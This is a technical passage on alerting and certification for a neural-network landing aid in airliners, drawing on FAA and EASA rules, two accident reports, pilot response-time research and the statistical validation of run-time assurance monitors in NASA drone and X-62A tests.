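A change of tier usually changes what the pilot has to do. When the landing network drops from full to limited authority, the pilot has to take over at 60 metres instead of 30. If the drop happens at 70 metres, the pilot has less than three seconds to take over, and a pilot who does not know about the change will do so too late.

No aviation rule found so far specifically covers alerts about neural networks. But the rules for large aeroplanes cover alerts, autopilots and flight controls of every kind, so a network that steers an airliner would have to comply with them.

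### What the rules require

The basic US rule on alerts, FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), sorts them by urgency:

| Level | The crew must | Colour | Attention-getting cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Know immediately and act immediately | Red | At least two of sight, sound and touch |
| Caution | Know immediately and act later | Amber or yellow | At least two of sight, sound and touch |
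| Advisory | Know, and perhaps act later | Anything but red or green | None specified |

An advisory alert has nothing to do with the advisory-only tier. The word is simply the name of the lowest alert level.

Under the same rule, pilots must be able to acknowledge and silence the cue for a warning or caution, unless the cue has to be continuous. An alert must disappear once the condition that caused it has ended. Designers must also minimise false and nuisance alerts. In Europe, EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 11* replaced the older alerting requirement with one that opens in almost the same words as this rule.

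The autopilot rule, eCFR's *Flight guidance system*, requires a warning that each pilot can see and hear when the autopilot disengages, and a caution when the automatic throttle does. This requirement probably does not apply if the landing network loses authority while the autopilot keeps following the radio beam, because the autopilot has not disengaged. The rule also requires the cockpit to show the system's current mode, including any transitions and reversions, and the position of a selector switch does not count as showing it. That requirement does apply, so the crew must be able to see the network's tier at all times.

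A stricter rule applies to automatic systems that an aircraft needs to meet its flight-characteristics requirements. FAA's *Stability augmentation and automatic and power-operated systems* (2022) requires a clear warning, which the pilot can notice without watching for it, of any failure that would be unsafe if the pilot did not know about it. This rule would cover a network that kept an unstable aircraft steady, but probably not the landing network, because it only estimates a position.

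The closest thing to a rule about tiers is recent. FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which took effect on 26 September 2024, added two requirements for flight control systems:

- The aircraft must alert the crew whenever the system enters a mode that significantly changes or degrades the aircraft's normal handling or operation.
- It must indicate when the primary controls are near the limit of their authority.

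The accompanying guidance, FAA's *Control Systems* (2024), lets designers indicate a mode without a conventional alert, as long as the indication meets the general alerting rules. It also calls for an alert about lost protections only if the loss is significant, which the designer has to judge. Moving the pilot's takeover from 30 metres to 60 would be hard to call insignificant.

The last of these rules, eCFR's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, requires equipment to behave predictably, to let the crew intervene and to help them manage their own errors. Predictability is difficult to achieve in a system with many tiers. If ten monitor conditions lead to four tiers, few pilots could predict which tier comes next, and the designer may have to simplify the conditions even if that makes the monitors less precise.

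European guidance on the equivalent rule, in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, warns against leaving a known source of error in a cockpit on the assumption that training or procedures will take care of it. It also calls for closer scrutiny of designs that use new technology or change the crew's tasks, and the landing network does both. This version dates from 2007, and EASA has since reworded the rule and its guidance.

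### What EASA asks of AI systems

EASA's draft *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the second issue of its concept paper on AI, contains three objectives for what a system should do when it fails. These objectives go beyond issuing an alert, but they are not binding, and the proposed third issue may change them.

Under HF-31, the system should diagnose the failure and tell the user what went wrong, why, and how it affects the output. This is difficult for the landing network because its monitor cannot determine whether the camera or the beam is wrong. A message that the camera has failed might therefore be false. Reporting that the two disagree would be accurate, but it might make the pilot distrust the beam, which the autopilot is now following. The best message is probably one that reports the disagreement and then says what the aircraft is doing about it.

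Under HF-32, the system should propose a solution, such as a backup or a manual procedure, and tell the user how long the problem will last. On an approach, the network cannot regain authority below 150 metres, so any loss of authority below that height will last for the rest of the approach.

Under HF-33, the system also helps carry out the solution. It proposes an action, the user confirms it, and the system acts. This sequence would be too slow for withdrawing the network's authority, but it suits a go-around, where the display proposes the maneuver, the pilot confirms by pressing the go-around button, and the autopilot flies it.

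An explanation of the cause can wait until after landing. The descent from 150 metres takes 41 seconds, so a pilot who spends ten seconds reading about glare loses about a quarter of the approach. EASA's next objective, HF-34, covers logging failures for later analysis, and the diagnosis is better recorded there.

### Choosing an alert for each transition

The rules set the alert levels but leave the designer to decide which change of tier gets which level. One procedure, based on the rules above, is to take each transition in turn:

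1. Decide whether the pilot must act now, soon or not at all. Compare the time left before the action is due with the time a pilot needs to carry it out.
2. Choose the level. Use a warning for now, a caution for soon, and an advisory alert if the pilot only needs to know. If nothing changes for the pilot, change the tier shown on the display and give no alert.
3. Write the message. State what the aircraft has lost, what still works and what to do.
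4. Decide when to inhibit the alert, meaning when to hold it back because it would distract the crew from something more urgent.
5. Decide whether the pilot can silence it, and how to recall the message afterwards.

For the third step, a digest of FAA guidance by the U.S. Department of Transportation (2013) recommends a fixed message format: a general heading, the subsystem concerned and the nature of the problem, such as "HYD", "L-R" and "LOW". The message is meant to direct the crew to the right checklist. Below 150 metres the crew has no time for one, so the message has to state the action itself.

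The table applies the procedure to the landing network, using illustrative heights and alert levels. The 75-metre boundary comes from the four seconds the pilot may need to take over, during which the aircraft descends about 15 metres.

| Change | Height | Alert | Lost | Still works | Pilot's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full authority to any lower tier | 150 to 75 m | Caution | Steering by the network | Beam approach | Take over at 60 m, not 30 m |
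| Full authority to any lower tier | 75 to 60 m | Warning | Steering by the network | Beam approach, down to 60 m | Take over if the runway is in sight; otherwise go around |
| Full authority lost | 60 to 30 m | Warning | All guidance to the runway | Automatic go-around | Take over if the runway is in sight; otherwise go around |
| Limited to advisory-only | 150 to 60 m | Advisory | The network's corrections | Beam approach, runway marker | None |
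| Limited or advisory-only to conventional system | 150 to 60 m | Advisory | Everything from the network | Beam approach | Stop using the marker |
| Beam fails in any tier | 150 to 60 m | Warning | All guidance to the runway | Automatic go-around | Take over if the runway is in sight; otherwise go around |
| Autopilot disengages | Any | Warning | Automatic flight | Manual controls | Fly the aircraft |

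The same fault can need a caution at 100 metres and a warning at 70. A fixed alert level for each fault would either alarm the crew needlessly at the greater height or fail to alarm them at the lower one.

Below 60 metres, the pilot is already landing by hand in every tier except full authority. If the marker disappears then, an alert would only draw the pilot's eyes away from the runway, so the designer could inhibit the alert until the aircraft has slowed down on the ground. The designer should never inhibit a warning that full authority has been lost.

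Pilots should be able to silence the caution once they have understood it. For time-critical warnings, however, the U.S. Department of Transportation digest recommends that the special tones repeat until the condition ends, unless the noise interferes with the crew's response. On the landing aircraft, the tone could stop when the pilot takes the controls or starts a go-around.

#### When the alert should disappear

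An alert must go away when its condition ends, so the designer has to define the condition carefully. Suppose the network loses its authority at 120 metres because of glare, and the glare ends at 100 metres. If the condition is the glare, the message disappears at 100 metres and the crew may think the network is steering again. The condition should be the loss of authority, which lasts for the rest of the approach.

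A fault can also end an alert by removing the data behind it. If the alert depends on a disagreement between the camera and the beam, and the camera stops sending data, the monitors can no longer measure the disagreement. The alert should stay on until the monitors have positive evidence that the network is healthy.

One fault can also set off several alerts. For example, a blocked lens stops the network's position output, removes the marker and trips the image monitor. The pilot needs only one message, with the rest available on another page.

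### Dropping to limited authority without an alert

In the limited tier the network still affects control, and the flight may feel the same, so a designer might prefer not to alert the crew. The FAA's 2009 proposal for the present alerting rule gives some support for this, stating that events that do not require the crew's awareness should not trigger an alert. Pilots also learn to ignore useful alerts when they get too many needless ones.

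If a network's authority is reduced without telling the crew, the pilot may not notice a growing out-of-trim force until they have to take it over. Suppose a network in a control role is correcting for unbalanced fuel and, in the limited tier, can move the ailerons by at most 5 degrees. If the correction grows steadily from 1 degree to 5 over 20 minutes, an alert at 3 degrees would come ten minutes before the network reaches its limit and the aircraft starts to roll.

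The 2024 rule about the limit of control authority addresses a similar danger, but only for the aircraft's primary controls. The designer's cap on the network can be well inside that limit, so the designer has to choose to apply the same principle to the cap. The FAA points out that some ordinary manoeuvres, such as a fast roll, use full control authority on purpose, so an alert that is too simple could go off when nothing is wrong.

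Lowering the network's authority without an alert is reasonable if the pilot's task and the next takeover point stay the same, the display still shows the tier, and an alert comes well before the network reaches its cap. A cruise network that suggests small speed changes to save fuel could meet these conditions. If it loses half its authority, the flight burns slightly more fuel and nobody has to act.

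The landing network does not meet the conditions for a silent drop in authority, because the drop changes the takeover height. Silence would also hide useful information from the crew. If the network's position drifts away from the beam at 0.1 metres per second, it takes 30 seconds to go from the 3-metre limit for full authority to the 6-metre limit for the next tier. In that time the aircraft descends 110 metres, which is most of the approach. Silence would spare pilots few cautions, since with a drop on one approach in 200, a pilot who flew 400 approaches a year would hear about two a year.

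### Two accidents after a change of control law

Two airliners crashed after their fly-by-wire computers dropped from normal to alternate law, which removes some of the protections against stalling. Neither aircraft had a neural network in its flight controls, but the accidents are relevant because in both, the automation gave up authority and the pilots then lost control of an aircraft they could still have flown.

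#### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The measured speeds no longer agreed, so the autopilot and automatic throttle disconnected and the flight controls changed to alternate law.

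The crew received an alert about the autopilot and a message that the aircraft was in alternate law with protections lost. No message directly reported the airspeed disagreement that had caused both. The pilot not flying soon said that they had lost the speeds, and mentioned alternate law. The other pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and stalled.

The stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. It stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, because the measured speed had become so low that the computers treated the angle-of-attack data as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, the correct response, the speed rose and the warning started again. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

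The crew knew which control law they were in but still did not understand what the aircraft was doing. For the landing network, a message that read only "limited authority" could fail in the same way, because it would give the state of the automation but not the takeover height the pilot needs.

#### Indonesia AirAsia 8501

On 28 December 2014, an Airbus A320 flying from Surabaya to Singapore had a recurring fault in the unit that limits the movement of its rudder. In its 2015 final report, Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, traced the fault to a cracked solder joint. The same caution appeared four times during the flight, and the crew followed the displayed procedure the first three times. After the fourth, the recorded data matched the effect of resetting the circuit breakers of the two computers involved.

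That removed the caution, but it also disconnected the autopilot and automatic throttle, put the controls into alternate law, and moved the rudder about 2 degrees, which rolled the aircraft to the left. The first officer did not move the sidestick until nine seconds later, when the bank angle had reached 54 degrees. The aircraft then climbed steeply and stalled. The captain called out "pull down", an ambiguous instruction, and for much of the descent the two pilots moved their sidesticks in opposite directions. All 162 people on board died.

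Here the repeated alert seems to have been part of the cause, since the crew lost the normal control law while trying to get rid of it. A landing network whose camera has a dirty lens could produce the same caution on every approach of the day. The crew should have an approved way to switch off the network without affecting the autopilot, and the designer should check what else shares the network's circuit breaker.

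#### How far the comparison goes

Both accidents support giving pilots a specific instruction when automation withdraws and avoiding alerts that come and go. They do not show how often pilots fail to cope. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings on similar Airbus aircraft and landed safely, and the BEA examined some of those flights.

The accidents also began in cruise, where the pilots had minutes to recover but did not expect to take over. On an approach, the pilot expects to take over within seconds and can often see the runway. Both Airbus crews knew at once that something had happened because the autopilot disconnected, but a landing network that gives a wrong output with high confidence might not trigger an alert.

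### How long pilots take to respond

Certification relies on standard assumptions about how quickly pilots respond. In its 2024 guidance on flight controls, the FAA adds up three times: the time to recognise the failure, the time to react and the time to operate any disconnect switch. Recognition should normally take at least one second. The clock for reaction then starts:

| Situation | Reaction time |
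|---|---|
| On the ground | 1 s |
| In the air below 1,000 feet | 1 s |
| Flying by hand above 1,000 feet | 1 s |
| On autopilot above 1,000 feet | 3 s |
| Control has to pass from one pilot to the other, in the first three situations | 3 s |

The landing network starts operating at 150 metres (about 490 feet), so its pilots get one second to recognise the failure and one to react. If the other pilot has to take the controls, the total is four seconds, the same as the delay in the running example. The time needed to operate a disconnect switch adds to either total.

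The pilot can recognise a problem from the aircraft's behaviour or from a reliable alert. The pilot cannot feel a slow drift, so the assumption that the pilot will recognise it depends on the alert.

Pilots' responses in experiments vary much more than the table suggests. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots responded appropriately and similarly to emergencies presented as they had been in training, but less appropriately and with wide variation when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) also found that their 20 pilots had more trouble following the trained stall recovery when the stall surprised them.

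Research on cars shows more clearly how much takeover times vary. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control when there was no emergency. The fastest took 1.9 seconds and the slowest 25.7. Drivers are not trained like pilots, and these had no need to hurry, so the figures do not transfer directly to a cockpit. But a design that allows only for the average response would give many of the slower people too little time.

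The effect on the landing aircraft is large. The table gives the height the aircraft needs to go around from a normal descent, assuming a 0.3 g pull-up and no added time for a disconnect switch.

| Response | Total delay | Height needed |
|---|---|---|
| Same pilot flies, certification assumption | 2 s | 9.6 m |
| Control passes to the other pilot | 4 s | 17 m |
| As slow as the first officer on Flight 8501 | 9 s | 35 m |

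A pilot who took nine seconds to respond at 30 metres would be too late, because the aircraft would reach the ground in about eight. A pilot on final approach should respond much faster than one surprised in cruise. Even so, a cautious designer would have the system announce the takeover a few seconds in advance, at about 45 metres for a takeover planned at 30, and have the autopilot go around if nobody responds.

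Assumptions about pilots' responses came under scrutiny after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which crews faced several alerts at once while MCAS moved the stabiliser. In September 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board recommended that the FAA make manufacturers consider how all the alerts and indications from a failure affect the pilots' response. The assumed response times, however, have hardly changed. The FAA's 2024 guidance allows a pilot on an approach two seconds, the same as its 2014 circular on autopilots. The FAA developed the 2024 guidance from recommendations that an industry working group made in 2001, and it gives no measurements of pilots to support the times.

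### Remote crews

A remote pilot has less time to respond than one in the cockpit, because the alert has to reach the ground and the pilot's command has to travel back to the aircraft. EASA's newest draft guidance covers remotely piloted operations.

A geostationary satellite is about 36,000 kilometres up, so a signal takes nearly a quarter of a second to go from the aircraft to the satellite and down to the pilot. The round trip takes about half a second, excluding processing time. The table adds some illustrative delays to the pilot's four seconds.

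| Round-trip delay | Total delay | Height needed to go around | Height to spare from 30 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 s | 17 m | 13 m |
| 0.5 s | 4.5 s | 19 m | 11 m |
| 1.5 s | 5.5 s | 22 m | 8 m |
| 3 s | 7 s | 28 m | 2 m |

Steering by hand over the link is harder than ordering a go-around. A pilot making quick corrections just before touchdown might work at about 2 radians per second. At that rate, a half-second delay reduces phase margin by 57 degrees, and the pilot would probably start to overcorrect. Landing by hand is therefore a poor last resort for a remotely piloted aircraft, which needs a conventional system that can land by itself or at least climb away.

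A remote pilot may also have lost sight of the runway. A blocked camera doesn't affect the view from the cockpit, but a remote pilot sees the runway through a camera. If that camera also feeds the network, one dirty lens leaves both without a usable image. A remotely piloted aircraft therefore needs a second camera, preferably behind a different piece of glass.

Sometimes the link fails altogether. If it drops out for eight seconds when the aircraft is at 60 metres, the aircraft will be at 30 metres before the pilot can receive an alert. The aircraft should therefore never wait for an answer. A simple rule would be to go around automatically unless the pilot's confirmation has arrived by a fixed height. If that height is 30 metres, the autopilot has 24 metres to spare. The pilot can then learn from the alert on the ground what the aircraft has already done.

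## Validating the thresholds

A developer has to show that each monitor trips in time on nearly every dangerous degradation and rarely trips on a healthy network. No aviation rule found so far gives a complete procedure for this. The sequence of steps below combines a run-time assurance standard, draft EASA guidance and the practice of flight-test teams.

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
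|---|---|---|
| 1. Derive the threshold from a hazard and a time budget | The monitor acts early enough if the assumptions are right | Whether the assumptions are right |
| 2. Fix the threshold, then test it on held-out recordings | Misses and false alarms in the recorded conditions | Performance in other conditions |
| 3. Simulate approaches with injected degradations | Results in thousands of rare or dangerous cases | Effects that the simulator leaves out |
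| 4. Run the real computers with a simulated aircraft | Delays, overloads and faulty connections | The effects of real weather and motion |
| 5. Put pilots in the simulator | Whether pilots can take over in time | How they respond when a failure surprises them in service |
| 6. Fly | Whether the whole chain works on a real aircraft | The rates of rare failures |
| 7. Monitor the network in service | Changes in how often the network degrades | The miss rate, unless the airline also records the true position |

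### From a hazard to a threshold

ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) defines two kinds of limit. The first is the set of predefined bounds that the aircraft must stay within. If it leaves them, the run-time assurance system has failed. The second is the trigger threshold, which lies inside those bounds. When the aircraft crosses it, the monitor switches to the conventional system. The standard requires the designer to quantify every delay from the sensor's input to the end of the recovery, and the gap between the two limits has to cover all of them.

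Suppose the safety assessment allows the landing aircraft to stray at most 6 metres from the centreline while its height is above 60 metres. The network's position estimate drifts sideways at 1 metre per second, and the autopilot follows it exactly.

| Cause | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor waits for five alarms in a row | 0.5 s | 0.5 m |
| Computers confirm the fault and switch | 0.1 s | 0.1 m |
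| Autopilot and control surfaces respond | 1.0 s | 1.0 m |
| Aircraft stops drifting, using 5° of bank | 1.2 s | 0.6 m |
| Error in the monitor's own position | – | 0.8 m |
| Total | 2.8 s | 3.0 m |

Subtracting 3 metres from 6 gives a threshold of 3 metres, the limit for full authority. This threshold works only for drifts of up to 1 metre per second. At 2 metres per second, the total comes to 6.3 metres, so even a threshold of zero would be too late, and the designer would have to cap the aircraft's sideways speed or shorten the delays.

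The time budget also determines whether a pilot can respond to an alarm or only an automatic system can. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a system that aims to warn a test pilot 0.25 seconds before a manoeuvre becomes unsafe. That could be enough for an automatic recovery, but an airline pilot would need longer, since FAA guidance normally allows at least one second just to recognise a failure.

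### Fixing the threshold before the final test

Engineers tune a threshold on one set of recordings and test it on a held-out set. If they adjust the threshold after seeing the results and repeat the test, the held-out recordings have become tuning data.

Repeated testing can mislead even when each test uses new data. A monitor that misses one degradation in 1,000 on average has a 5% chance of catching all of the degradations in a set of 3,000. If engineers try 20 versions of equal quality, each on a new set of 3,000, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

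The held-out recordings should come from different approaches, and preferably from different airports and seasons. A camera that takes ten images a second records about 410 between a height of 150 metres and touchdown. If engineers divide them at random, almost identical images will end up in both sets.

### How many degradations the test needs

If the monitor misses a fraction p of dangerous degradations, the probability of N independent trials without a miss is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%:

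(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N

Showing that the miss rate is below 0.001 takes about 3,000 dangerous degradations without a miss. If the monitor misses one, the developer needs about 4,740 trials to support the same claim, and if it misses two, about 6,300. The developer has to choose the number of trials in advance, because adding more until the result is good enough would bias it.

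A monitor is likely to pass only if its true miss rate is much lower than the claimed rate. One that misses one degradation in 2,000 has only a 22% chance of detecting all 3,000 in the test. For a 90% chance, its true miss rate would have to be about one in 28,500.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the test uses 3,000 images of snow from 30 approaches. If the monitor gives the same result for every image in an approach, the test has only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound on the miss rate is about 10%.

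A test with the wrong mix of conditions is just as misleading. If snow causes a tenth of the dangerous degradations in service and the monitor misses half of those, its overall miss rate is at least 5%. A test of 3,000 degradations, none caused by snow, could produce no misses and appear to support a rate 50 times lower.

If one approach in 10,000 has a dangerous degradation, it would take 30 million approaches for 3,000 of them to occur naturally, so developers have to create most of them artificially.

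### Comparing the result with a safety target

With one dangerous degradation per 10,000 approaches and a miss rate of up to 0.001, up to 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ dangerous degradations per approach go undetected. Because regulators set targets per flight hour, the developer has to convert this rate. If the average flight lasts two hours and ends in one approach, the rate is up to 5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, which is 50 times the target of 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic failures. It would be up to 100 times the target for one-hour flights and up to ten times for ten-hour flights.

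The table shows how good the monitor would have to be without any other protection, assuming two-hour flights.

| Worst outcome of a missed degradation | Target per flight hour | Target per approach | Highest miss rate allowed | Trials needed with no misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 5 | 15 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 500 | 1,500 |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 50,000 | 150,000 |

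A test of 3,000 degradations is therefore enough for a hazardous outcome but far too small for a catastrophic one. Even these figures are lenient, because the target for a failure condition covers all its causes, and the network's failures can account for only part of it. The developer also needs evidence for the assumed rate of dangerous degradations. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 approaches takes about 30,000 approaches without a dangerous degradation.

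Testing the whole system in flight would take far longer. By the same rule, showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour requires 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 3,400 years for a hundred aircraft flying day and night. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) states that assuring an autonomous control system by traditional verification may take hundreds of billions of hours.

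#### Why the other protections must be independent

If the monitor has a miss rate of 0.001, other protections must stop at least 49 of every 50 degradations it misses to meet the catastrophic target. On the landing aircraft, the main protection is the pilot looking at the runway. The developer could test this in a simulator with the monitor switched off. If pilots caught the error on all of 150 independent approaches, the upper bound on their failure rate would be one in 50.

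Multiplying the monitor's failure rate by the pilot's is valid only if the two fail independently. Suppose the pilot normally misses one error in 50, but haze causes a fifth of the degradations that the monitor misses, and the pilot catches only half of those. The pilot's overall failure rate for degradations the monitor misses is then 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.116, nearly six times the allowed 0.02.

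The developer therefore has to prove independence by looking for causes that the protections share, including the weather. ARP4761, the industry standard for safety assessment, includes methods for this, called common cause analysis. The tests should then apply each shared cause to both protections at once, for example by putting haze in both the camera's image and the pilot's view.

### Simulating rare degradations

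In a simulator, engineers can add glare, snow, lens dirt or a false shift in position at any point of an approach. The simulator also records the aircraft's true position, so they can identify every miss.

Choosing conditions at random wastes most of the runs on easy cases. Importance sampling solves this by simulating hard cases more often and giving each one less weight in the result. If m_i is 1 when the monitor misses the degradation in run i and 0 otherwise, the estimated miss rate is:

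(1/N) × the sum of m_i·p(x_i)/q(x_i)

Here p(x_i) is how often the conditions in run i occur among real degradations, and q(x_i) is how often they occur in the simulations.

Suppose low sun on a wet runway accounts for one dangerous degradation in 1,000. The monitor misses a tenth of these and none of the others, so its overall miss rate is one in 10,000. Random simulation would need about a million runs to produce 100 misses, but 2,000 are enough if half of them have these conditions. Each miss is then weighted by the conditions' real frequency divided by their frequency in the simulation, 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimated miss rate is 100 × 0.002/2,000, which gives the correct one in 10,000.

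The weights are only as accurate as the weather statistics behind them. If low sun on a wet runway is ten times as common as the developer thinks, the true miss rate is ten times the estimate. The method also gives no estimate for a condition that nobody simulated. A search for failures, like the one NASA ran on its taxiing network, can find new conditions, but the share of its runs that fail does not measure how often the network would fail in operation.

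### Differences between simulation and flight

Simulators leave out effects that matter in flight. When AI agents first learned air combat in simulation for the US military's X-62A project, the simulator had no rules to stop them overloading the aircraft's structure, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The developers added those rules before the agents flew. After the first flights, DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reported no major problems but some differences from the simulated results.

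Small differences between assumed and measured values can change a threshold. Suppose flight tests show that the landing aircraft takes 1.3 seconds to respond instead of 1.0. At a drift of 1 metre per second, the threshold has to fall from 3 metres to 2.7. With the error distribution used earlier, the false alarm rate then rises from one in 1,000 checks to about one in 330.

Developers can prepare a network for such differences by randomly varying the simulator's physics during training, so that the real aircraft falls within the range. Aerospace America reports that a US Air Force project called Have Remy did this in 2025 with agents that evade simulated missiles. Varying the physics is also useful for testing a monitor, because it shows how far the aircraft can differ from the model before the time budget fails.

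### Hardware and pilots in the loop

*Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes a full test sequence for a controller that keeps learning in flight. The aircraft was a Cessna Citation II, certified under the European rules for large aeroplanes and fitted with an experimental fly-by-wire system.

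1. The engineers simulated both the controller and the aircraft on a desktop computer.
2. They replaced the controller model with the code that would fly, and checked that it gave similar results.
3. They connected that code to a real-time model of the aircraft through the communication software used on board.
4. On the ground, they connected it to the aircraft's real sensors and actuators and sent dummy commands.
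5. They flew it.

Each step replaces only part of the simulation, so engineers can trace a new problem more easily. In the third and fourth steps, a developer can also measure the delays in the time budget instead of assuming them.

The paper lists 15 requirements and marks which ones the team tested. The team did not test four of them: behaviour in turbulence, the speed and accuracy of the controller's response, tolerance of an engine failure, and handling qualities. A landing network would need testing on all four, since turbulence or an engine failure may make it lose authority. The team tested how the controller adapted to lowered flaps and landing gear, which change the aircraft's aerodynamics at much less risk than a real failure.

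Pilots join the simulations to test whether they notice the alert and take over within the time allowed. They can also judge qualities that are hard to quantify. Singletary and colleagues, for example, used pilots' comments about how the backup turn felt to help tune it in their Guardrails system.

### NASA's tests on small uncrewed aircraft

NASA has flown more than 100 tests of run-time assurance on small drones. In *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, Ancel, Moore and colleagues describe an eight-rotor drone with a commercial autopilot and a separate monitoring system. The team treated the autopilot as untrusted software, although it was not a neural network.

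In the first 61 flights, from August 2021 to July 2022, the monitor was not connected to the autopilot. It recorded what it would have done, and the team checked those decisions afterwards. In the next 54 flights, up to October 2023, its commands reached the autopilot. The same order would suit the landing network, because a disconnected monitor can reveal false alarms without disturbing the flight.

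The thresholds were simple:

| Hazard | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Building nearby | Closer than 50 feet | Hover |
| Pilot's radio link lost | Control pulse shorter than 950 microseconds | Fly to an assigned landing place |
| Battery low | Less than 200 seconds of flight left | Land immediately |

If several hazards occurred together, an immediate landing took priority, followed by an assigned landing and then hovering. The pilot had a switch that disconnected the monitor from the autopilot.

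The paper analyses two flights in detail. In the first, the monitor correctly commanded two hovers, an assigned landing and an immediate landing, and the pilot took over after each. In the second, it responded to six hazards. The second flight also had an apparently unplanned fault. A radio link to the ground weakened, and the autopilot's own safety response sent the drone towards a landing place before the monitor acted. An airliner could have the same problem if its landing monitor and another automatic system responded differently to the same fault. NASA is now studying how to coordinate such systems.

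The buildings and crowds in these tests were virtual, so the monitor had perfect information about the obstacles. The team also entered a constant wind of 8 metres per second by hand. Ancel, Moore and colleagues conclude that the tests gave good verification but not full validation. The flights showed that the software followed its rules, but not that the rules would be right in a real city. The paper gives no miss rate.

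### Learned agents on the X-62A

The strongest flight evidence on learned controllers comes from the X-62A, the modified F-16 also used in the Guardrails tests. AI agents flew it on 12 test flights in December 2022, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports 21 test flights in all, during which the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In 2023 the agents flew mock dogfights against F-16s with human pilots, closing to within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour.

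The Air Current reports that the aircraft is protected by a conventional system from the late 1990s, which monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. The team left this system unchanged when it added the AI agents. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, says that after a trip the situation still seems to get worse at first, then slowly improves. This recovery period is part of the time budget.

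Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues explain that the trips leave the safety pilot enough room to recover because experiments have to stay inside a flight envelope smaller than the aircraft's full one. For a planned test of a neural network in formation flight, they propose a filter to prevent collisions, with the trips and the safety pilot as backups. The flights would take place only by day, in clear weather and above a minimum altitude. The other aircraft could be simulated at first.

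Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that they never had to take control in the earlier flights either, though it counts 21 flights before the dogfights, not 21 in total. With no interventions in 21 flights, the 95% upper bound on the intervention rate is still about 13% per flight. This bound assumes that every flight tested the same system, but the software kept changing. None of these accounts includes how often the automatic trips operated, which would be more useful for judging the thresholds.

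Have Remy added about six flights in 2025, with at least five agents. The crew took over after each simulated missile attack, or when an agent exceeded the safety limits. Once, an agent needed to turn left but banked right and pushed the nose down, so the crew floated out of their seats. That manoeuvre may be acceptable in a fighter, but an airliner would need much tighter g-force limits. In a later experiment, the X-62A made 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts*.

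The X-62A flights show that trusted limits and an alert pilot can make it safe to test an unproven network. An airliner at 60 metres has much less room to recover, and its pilots are not waiting for the network to fail.

### Dividing the assurance between the parts

F3269-21 lets a developer use a network that has not gone through the usual assurance process if trusted parts surround it. The safety assessment sets the assurance level of those parts according to the hazard a network failure could cause. The standard refers to ARP4754A and ARP4761 for assessment methods.

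| Part in F3269-21 | On the landing aircraft | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | The network | None required by this standard |
| Input manager | Software that checks data before the monitor uses them | Level set by the safety assessment |
| Safety monitor | Comparison with the radio beam, and the other monitors | Level set by the safety assessment |
| Switch | Software that selects the network or the beam | Level set by the safety assessment |
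| Recovery function | Conventional autopilot, including the go-around | Level set by the safety assessment |

If a network error could have hazardous effects, the bottom four parts would normally need level B. The switch is the simplest of them, but if it sticks, the monitor and the conventional system are useless. NASA divided its drones' systems in a similar way. One of the monitors, Safeguard, kept the drone inside its permitted area. Ancel, Young and colleagues write in *Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management* that Safeguard ran on isolated hardware and met NASA's software standard for uncrewed spacecraft.

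The standard also limits where the network may operate. If D_M is the set of conditions in which the monitors can detect misbehaviour, and D_RF the set in which a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe, the system covers only their overlap:

D_RTA = D_RF ∩ D_M

At a runway with no radio beam, the landing monitor has nothing to compare the network's output with. Those approaches lie outside the overlap, so the network is not allowed authority there unless the designer adds another source of position.

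F3269-21 also recommends that the designer specify an acceptable false-alarm rate and prevent frequent switching, and it requires that switching cause no adverse transients. It warns designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poor network.

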